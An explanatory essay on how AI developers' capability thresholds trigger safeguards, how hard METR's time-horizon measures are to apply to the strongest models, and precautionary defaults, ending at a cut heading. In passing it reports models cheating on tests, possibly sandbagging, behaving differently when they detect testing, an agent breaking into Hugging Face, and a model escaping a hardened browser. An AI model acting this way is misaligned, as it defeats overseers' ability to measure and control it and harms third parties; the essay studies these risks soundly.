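# Acting on AI capability thresholds when the strongest models are the hardest to measure

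## How capability thresholds trigger obligations

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon, at which the model's developer takes on extra duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set such thresholds in published safety frameworks. Each framework states which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Most of the duties concern safeguards, such as filters that block misuse, limits on who may use the model, and protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere). In the most serious cases, the company commits to stop development. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some lawmakers have since written related duties into law.

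Strong safeguards cost money and hinder legitimate users, and for years most models were too weak to need them. A threshold lets a company commit in advance to safeguards for strong models without applying them to weak ones. This works only if the company can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### The if-then structure

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI derives a capability threshold for biological weapons from a threat model, an account of who could cause what harm and by what route. The worry is that terrorists without state backing could attack more often, using known agents. OpenAI sets the threshold, which it labels "High", at the level of help to novices that would make such attacks significantly more likely.

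Next, every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the dangerous level. The questions cover the stages from the first idea for a weapon to acquiring, growing and releasing the agent. If more evidence is needed, OpenAI can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous help. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals. Bringing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation.

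The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has reached the capability threshold. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a score above the indicative threshold does not decide the outcome by itself. The group also has to judge how well performance on a test indicates what people could do with the model in the world, which is what the capability threshold concerns.

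If the group finds that a model is at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it, along with stronger security. The level above High is "Critical", which in biology includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. At that level, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Models also improve between tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore adds "alert thresholds" below the main ones, meant to flag a model that could reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. The margin between the alert and main thresholds is a safety buffer.

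### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of tying developers' obligations to capability thresholds in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. Days later, at a government summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR later counted twelve developers with published policies.

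Holden Karnofsky set out the general form of these obligations in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs time to build them. Part of the attraction is political, because people who disagree about how soon a capability will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does.

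The companies soon made their policies less specific as they gained experience. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer of six times the current model's "effective compute", a measure that combines the computation used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests in one domain had not aimed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the number and its list of prespecified tests in October 2024, and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. The changelog also records a February 2026 rewrite that based the policy on regular risk reports. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*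 (2026), posted in August, that it would revise its own framework, which may also become less specific.

### One threshold in three wordings

All three companies have a threshold for helping people who are not experts to cause mass casualties, and the current texts define it differently.

| Developer | Who gets the help | What the help leads to | Compared with | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
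| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No baseline stated | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | The tools available in 2021 | The Safety Advisory Group makes the finding; company leaders accept or reject its recommendations |
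| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | A world without generative AI | An "appropriate governance function" |

These differences could change whether a model is found to cross a threshold. A model that could guide a novice through making a toxin, but not through spreading it, would seem to meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, which also requires help with deployment. Google DeepMind's definition depends on expected harm, and therefore on how many people would try and how often they would succeed, which testing the model alone can't show. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but none of the three definitions puts a number on how much help a model must give to cross the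 threshold. Two careful assessors could therefore reach different findings from the same test results, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Each deciding body is part of the company that built the model. OpenAI adds oversight by a committee of its board. At Anthropic, the two officers make the decisions and share them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a governance role at the company.

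### Capability, risk and compute

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguished capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which define how much harm, at what probability, is too much. A risk threshold might, for example, forbid any release that raises the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what people ultimately care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

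Crossing a capability threshold starts an inquiry into risk, and the outcome can change even if the model does not, because risk also depends on how the model is deployed. A model may endanger nobody when only a few vetted testers can use it, but endanger many people if it is released to the public without safeguards. Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches no threshold as an acceptable risk. It can still release a model that reaches a misuse threshold if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, given its safeguards, the scale of the release and what other public models already offer. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase overall risk and that they remain stricter than the rival's.

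Compute thresholds are cruder measures, based on the number of calculations used to train a model, which the developer can work out before running any tests. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Such a count shows little about whether a model can help with a weapon, since better algorithms and data can make one model far more capable than another trained on the same budget. It is most useful for deciding when to assess a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a new full assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last one or six months of accumulated improvements to a model after its initial training.

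### Ruling out, ruling in, and the gap between them

A developer rules out a threshold by showing with enough confidence that a model is below it, and rules it in by showing with enough confidence that the model is above it. If the developer treats a model as above the threshold when it is below, that is a false alarm, and the developer adds safeguards that nobody needed. The opposite error is a missed crossing, where the developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it called for.

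In a hypothetical example, a developer must apply special safeguards to its model, Heron, if at least 30% of novices could complete a certain laboratory procedure with the model's help. The developer tests 25 novices, and six (24%) succeed. Because the sample is small, the 90% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, running from about 13% to 40%. The developer can rule the threshold out if the whole interval is below 30% and rule it in if the whole interval is above 30%. Heron's interval includes 30%, so the developer can do neither.

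Nobody has shown Heron to be either above or below the threshold. If duties begin only when a model is shown to be above it, the developer may release Heron with no special safeguards, and will have missed a crossing if Heron's true rate is 35%. If duties apply unless a model is shown to be below it, all of them apply to Heron, which is a false alarm if the true rate is 20%. The trial and the threshold are the same in both cases, so whoever writes the rule has to choose which duties apply when the result is inconclusive. If they don't, whoever applies the rule will make that choice.

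The choice of rule would not matter for a much weaker model. If one novice in 25 had succeeded, the interval would have ended at about 16%, and the developer would have no extra obligations under either rule. Better measurement also helps. If 60 of 250 novices had succeeded, the rate would still be 24%, but the upper end would fall to about 29%, and the developer could narrowly rule out the threshold. If the rule required 99% confidence instead of 90%, the upper end would rise to about 32%, and the developer could no longer rule it out. How much confidence to require is a policy decision that cannot be derived from the statistics.

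Heron is an easy case because its only uncertainty comes from the number of people in the trial. In practice, testers may also fail to bring out everything the model can do, and a larger trial does not fix that. OpenAI treats any one-time attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Showing that a model has an ability is therefore easier than showing that it lacks one, since one convincing demonstration can be enough, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right method.

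The companies differ in how they handle uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic undertook to act as though a model had crossed the threshold whenever it could not show, as required, that the model was sufficiently below it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research, but OpenAI lists no default for cases that remain uncertain after the research. Google DeepMind included the uncertainty in the definition of one of its lower thresholds, which concerns a model's ability to evade oversight. A model reaches that threshold when the company "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

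In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in hacking for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Before it knew whether Astra had reached that level, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. (It had also paused some training after a separate incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so doubt about Astra explains only part of the slowdown.) Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. In expert-led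 tests, Astra had, among other things, broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer running it.

Astra spent less than a month in the gap because its abilities could be demonstrated clearly. Other findings have stayed unresolved for longer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out its AI research thresholds by showing that a model failed at something easier, a wide range of software tasks of two to eight hours each. This method stops working once models can do the easier tasks.

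The newest model is the most likely to have crossed a capability threshold, but it is also the hardest to measure, because many of the tests that gave clear results for earlier models no longer do. Any rule built on capability thresholds therefore has to specify what a developer must do when it cannot show whether a model is above or below the threshold.

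## Why the strongest model's score depends most on assumptions

METR's time horizon is a well-documented example of a test that is becoming too easy for the strongest models. METR publishes the formula, and in March 2026 it also published an analysis of how much the results change under other reasonable choices. The measure uses mostly software and research tasks, so it is most relevant to AI research thresholds. But any test has the same problem once the best models pass nearly all of its tasks.

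Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon measures how difficult the work is in human hours, not how long the model can run on its own. Models usually finish much faster than people do.

### From test results to a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, each with a length, which is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the suite that METR used for most of 2026, which had 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. METR recruited software engineers and timed their attempts, typically about four per task. It then took the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of a single very slow attempt. For the 29% of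 tasks without usable timings, it used an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts every task, usually eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

METR fits a curve to each model's results:

success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. h and β describe the model. When a task's length equals h, the difference in the brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so doubling a task's length halves the odds if β is 1 and cuts them by about a third if β is 0.6.

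METR uses maximum likelihood, choosing the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives each task in a large family less weight, so that a cluster of near-duplicates does not dominate the result. It also fits each model separately, so results from weaker models do not help estimate the strongest model's curve.

To get a confidence interval, METR uses a bootstrap, which imitates repeated experiments by resampling the data. METR draws a new set of task families at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to each resampled data set. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval, which indicates how much the estimate might have varied if METR had written a different set of similar tasks. The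 interval does not account for possible errors in the shape of the curve or the recorded task lengths.

### What the curve fills in for Claude Opus 4.6

METR's March analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon of any model METR had measured. Its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine β, the slope of the curve relating success to task length. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so (12/1.17)^β must equal 4, and β is about 0.6.

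The formula then gives a success rate for tasks of any length, including lengths METR never tested. On a 30-hour task, the odds are (12/30)^0.6, or about 0.58, so the success rate is 37%. It falls to 20% only at about 120 hours. But the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR would have recorded the same results and published the same horizon whether Opus 4.6 could finish most longer tasks or none of them. GPT-4 didn't have this problem because its horizon was about four minutes, and the suite had plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that.

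Because there is so little data on long tasks, results on short tasks have a surprisingly large influence. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. Maximum likelihood penalises confident errors heavily. A failure counts about ten times as much against a curve that predicted 99.9% success as against one that predicted 50%. Fitting therefore flattens the curve so that it predicts a few failures on easy tasks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so flattening it for short tasks also flattens it for long ones, and a strong model's predicted success rate then falls to 50% at a longer task length.

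METR tested the effect by replacing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The fitted curve became steeper, which lowered the implied success rate on 30-hour tasks from 37% to about 25%, even though there was no new evidence about long tasks.

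An error that METR corrected on 3 March worked in a similar way. METR's code penalised steep slopes, a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to stop a fit from following noise too closely. The penalty slightly flattened every curve, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing it reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

The analysis also covered choices that were not errors, where another competent statistician might have decided differently.

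| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | About 9 h |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | About 25–40% lower |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

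The alternative curves included one that allowed a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, and several that did not assume a fixed shape. METR compared them by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and checking how well each curve predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it put Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes. The headline figure was about 40% higher. Nguyen and Fithian also found that the shared-slope curve beat METR's standard one on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. But these comparisons can only test predictions about tasks in the suite, so they can't establish which curve is right beyond 30 hours.

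The private-task result has a different cause. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but shortens Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research problems. On four of the five, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of its attempts, while the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. METR treated the high scores as genuine and interpreted the drop as a sign that a few tasks can change the estimate substantially.

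The recorded task lengths are also rough. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those that METR overestimated, so the errors do not cancel out at the top of the range. A model that completes a "20-hour" task may have done only 10 hours' work. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to noise-free data. For the standard curve, this lowered the horizon estimate by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

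That correction is uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect on the horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. But the correction did bring the competing curves closer together. After it was applied, the four curves that METR could compare gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

METR nevertheless considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analytical choices. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the published 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, which Becker put at 14.5 hours, to "something like eight or 20 hours". All the estimates in the table lie inside the 95% interval, and all the alternatives lie between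 5 and 12 hours. The interval extends so far above 12 hours mainly because the suite had too few tasks hard enough to rule out the higher values.

METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that Anthropic announced in April, ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, entirely within the interval for Opus 4.6. Differences between models are somewhat better established than this overlap suggests. One of the original paper's authors explained in a later note for METR that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so an unlucky selection of tasks shifts all their scores together. That helps to rank models, but applying a capability threshold requires knowing where a single model stands relative to a fixed level.

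In the hypothetical Heron case, the developer could narrow its interval by testing 250 novices instead of 25. Running Opus 4.6 hundreds of times on the same tasks would have helped much less, because the missing information was about tasks the suite did not contain.

### Saturation and the repair of November 2026

A test is saturated when the best models nearly pass it, so it no longer sets an upper limit on estimates of their ability. On most tests, scores then level off. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and they can hardly go higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. But a time horizon has no maximum score, so the estimate keeps rising as models approach the end of METR's suite, and the top of its interval rises far above it.

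METR has had to extend the suite repeatedly. In January 2026, it added more long tasks, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate (METR, 2026). The upper limit for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month, was about 5.5 times the estimate. By August, METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite.

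*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks, including some that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the old suite. On tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The harder tasks let METR again observe where strong models begin to fail, so a figure of 27 hours now rests on results from tasks in that range. The old method would have relied on the shape of the curve.

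The lengths of the new tasks are less certain. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human completion times are estimates. This was already true of the longest tasks in the January suite, where METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Longer tasks are expensive and impractical to time. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give up weeks of work to make one.

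Adding more tasks will reduce the error if METR's experts misjudge the length of long tasks at random, but not if they consistently judge them too long or too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

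The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If METR overestimates all task lengths by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the rate of growth stays the same. METR designed the measure to estimate this trend. In its note on limitations, METR pointed out that whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the trend. By contrast, a developer applying a capability threshold can ignore most of the history but must know how capable the newest model is.

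The repair may not last long either. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model will reach 160 hours, about a working month, roughly nine months after one reaches 27 hours. To measure that model properly, METR will need tasks that take people longer than a working month.

The November update also included tasks that require judgment, which are closer to the parts of AI research that a program cannot grade. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did see some progress in designing evaluations, rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".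 But METR has only a few such tasks, and the ratings do not convert into hours. METR's Matt Putz described this kind of work as "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

The available tests still cannot measure the strongest models well. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release and concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this conclusion mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic had disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain about this. METR had much more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined the speed of the company's research instead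 of a test score.

### Errors that more tasks do not remove

The bootstrap interval describes how much an estimate could vary, up or down, because of which tasks happened to be selected. This noise shrinks as METR adds tasks. Resampling the tasks does not reveal a bias, which shifts the estimate in the same direction however many tasks there are.

Some biases probably make the strongest models look better than they are. Most of METR's alternative analyses lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, and the lengths of long tasks are probably overestimated, which would also inflate the horizon. Using tasks that a program can mark may inflate it further. Developers train models intensively on such tasks, so METR considers it hard to write them without overstating how well models do real work.

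Experience inside companies supports this concern. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its general index of AI capabilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolated horizons at 80% success, which were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are weaker evidence against METR's measurements than they seem, because Naam derived the longer horizons from a different index of ability, not from METR's tests. The companies' staff also chose which tasks to hand over, and may have chosen unusually awkward ones. Still, a gap that large is hard to attribute to statistical noise.

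Other choices make horizons too short. METR calculates task lengths only from successful human attempts, although someone who gives up after ten hours has provided some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. METR argues that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But the people METR timed were less skilled than the best engineers at AI companies, whose faster times would shorten the horizons.

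The curve can also underestimate a model's horizon. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve. It was the top-scoring model when METR published the first chart in March 2025, so the measure has had this problem at the edge of the suite from the start.

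A rule that relied on time horizons would also have to specify a success rate, and the direction of the bias can depend on that rate. The changes that lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 often raise its 80% horizon, sometimes by as much as 100%. From the same data, a developer might therefore overestimate the model using the 50% figure and underestimate it using the 80% figure. Neither figure suits every danger, because an attacker who can try again after each failure may need only occasional success, while a company would not hand over some kinds of work without a success rate of 98% or more. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, which is more than its whole 2026 suite contained before the November update.

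All these biases arise from how METR turns results into a number. The results themselves may also understate what a model can do. One reason is weak elicitation. A tester may give the model poor instructions, too little time, or unsuitable scaffolding, the software that lets a model run programs and work through a task in steps. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR tried OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the companies' own coding tools, and found no significant difference from its own scaffolding. But this covers only one part of elicitation, and somebody may later find better scaffolding than these existing tools.

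A model might also underperform deliberately, for example to avoid further restrictions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked for this in GPT-5. An automated review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. The automated review also found many cases of cheating, which inflates a model's score unless testers catch it. METR expected to need considerable further work to extend this approach to more capable models. The approach also depends on reasoning that testers can inspect and honest answers from the developer, neither of which an outside tester controls.

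A related problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, even if it has no intention to deceive. Test tasks often differ from real work in recognisable ways, such as tidy instructions and a clear end point. A model that responds to these signs may do better or worse in real work than its score suggests. More attempts do not help, because they all take place under the same conditions. Testers can make the tasks more realistic or examine the model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, but neither method shows how many hours to add to or subtract from the score.

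The published interval therefore doesn't account for hidden ability. The upper limit of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 allows for an unlucky choice of tasks, but not for abilities that the testers failed to elicit. Most of the quantified corrections lower the strongest model's 50% horizon, but this doesn't mean the true figure is probably lower, because nobody has quantified the main reasons it might be higher. A developer that wants to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold needs separate evidence on elicitation and deliberate underperformance, even if the whole interval lies below the threshold.

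### Whether a capability score has a meaningful scale

Even if METR could measure a model's time horizon exactly, Lewis (2026) argues in the August post *General capability* that the number could not show how much better one model is than another. That would require an interval scale, on which each step represents the same amount of what is being measured, as one degree Celsius does for temperature. Benchmarks and time horizons measure things related to capability, but the same increase in score may correspond to a large gain in ability at one point on the scale and a tiny gain at another. Lewis accepts that scores can usually rank models, but argues that they cannot support claims that a model was a "big leap" or that progress is exponential.

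Ten hours is exactly twice five, but a ten-hour task need not be twice as difficult for an AI model as a five-hour one. Nguyen and Fithian tested how difficulty relates to time by estimating each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time humans need over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

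The comparison between Opus 4.6 and the previous leader, GPT-5.2, illustrates Lewis's distinction between the order of models and the size of the gaps between them. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, but on private tasks alone it was just over 7 hours. If GPT-5.2's score changed as little on those tasks as most other models' did, Opus 4.6 would probably still rank first, but most of its lead would disappear.

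A capability threshold in principle requires only an ordering, because a developer needs to know just whether a model is above or below a certain level. Stretching or squeezing the scale does not change which models are above that level. If a threshold were set at 40 hours, replacing hours with their logarithms, or with Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty scores, would leave the same models on each side. To that extent, Lewis's argument does not undermine thresholds.

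It is a bigger problem for safety buffers, because a buffer is a distance. In the range that Nguyen and Fithian studied, a company that acted at 3 minutes to protect a threshold at 30 minutes would get little warning, because a small improvement could take a model across the whole gap. The same tenfold margin below a 5-hour threshold would give much more warning. Anthropic's original buffer, a sixfold increase in effective compute, had a version of this problem, since equal increases in compute need not bring equal increases in dangerous ability. A forecast of when a model will cross a threshold has the same weakness if it assumes that each doubling of the horizon is an equal step towards danger.

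Even the order of models can change with the kind of work. In a follow-up study, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work. Much of Opus 4.6's lead came from a few optimisation problems. If one model is better at software and another at laboratory guidance, no single ranking shows which is closer to a biological threshold, so a developer needs to test the specific ability that the threshold describes.

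The scale matters most when someone has to decide what score should count as dangerous. Before any model has crossed the threshold, the developer has only the scores of models it believes to be safe, and must judge how much further its strongest model yet would have to go to become dangerous. An ordering of the models is not enough for that, because it does not show how far apart they are. If researchers had already shown that one model gave novices dangerous help, the developer would not need an interval scale, because any model that scored higher on a relevant test would be a concern.

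## Acting as if the threshold is crossed when that cannot be ruled out

Under a precautionary default, a developer that can't tell whether its strongest model has crossed a threshold applies the threshold's duties anyway and lifts them if later evidence shows that the model is below it. Anthropic wrote such a default into its 2025 policy. OpenAI's framework does not contain one, but the company has acted on the same principle in several releases.

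The main argument for the default is that a developer can usually undo a precaution that proves unnecessary, such as a filter, but cannot recall model weights that a thief has copied or laboratory advice that a terrorist has used. Waiting for certainty may also mean waiting until the harm has happened. OpenAI made this point in June 2025, when it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it was adding safeguards. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears 'High' Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes the company as rejecting the idea that it should "wait and see" whether an attack occurred before deciding how much protection to use.

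If duties begin only once somebody has shown that a model is above the threshold, a company can postpone them by testing less. Under a precautionary default, a company that wants to avoid the duties has to produce evidence that its model is below the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025, it had released every model under the second level, ASL-2. ASL-3 adds protection against people with basic technical training who want help with weapons of mass destruction, and against theft of the model's weights by capable groups without state backing. Anthropic's default was to apply these protections unless a model was clearly below the corresponding threshold.

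Claude Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had not determined whether the model needed them. The test results in the system card, the safety document published with the model, were mixed.

| Test | Level set in advance | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
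| Planning trial with human participants | Acceptable risk up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| First virology task | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% |
| Second virology task | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
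| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the experts, like the previous model |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff at Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points.

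The ratio of 2.53 was inside the range that Anthropic had defined as acceptable. The company still considered it too close to the limit to rule out the threshold, and the numbers support that caution. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score with Opus 4 would have exceeded the limit. The trial was even less suited to ruling the threshold in. With the control group at 25%, a perfect plan from every participant would have been only a fourfold improvement, so no model could have reached the fivefold mark. (Anthropic had an alternative criterion based on raw scores.)

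Other evidence suggested that Opus 4 was less dangerous than its scores implied. Every participant in the trial made at least one critical error. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the model over three days, found substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also mistakes that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic also did not know how an improvement on paper translates into success in a laboratory, and used a probabilistic model to estimate this.

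Anthropic did not apply the default mechanically to Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model it released at the same time. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, and neither result ruled out a crossing. But its ratio in the planning trial was only 1.70, and Deloitte's specialists found it clearly weaker than Opus 4. Anthropic judged it below the threshold and released it under ASL-2. Even with a precautionary default, somebody still has to judge whether mixed results, taken together, rule out a crossing.

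Anthropic had chosen the stronger protections before it had all of these results. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 earlier in the year, it decided to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it had not shown that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected the first version to have faults that would only appear in use.

ASL-3 required protections against misuse and theft. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that read users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. It also monitored conversations more thoroughly after they took place, paid outside researchers to find ways past the classifiers, and exempted vetted organisations from some of the blocking. To prevent theft, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. For example, access to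 the model's weights required a second person's approval, and limits on outgoing data made the large weights file slower to copy.

The security duty was slightly lighter than it would have been at the start of the month. On 14 May, Anthropic had amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. A default guarantees that some duties apply, but the developer may still control what those duties require.

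### ChatGPT agent in July 2025

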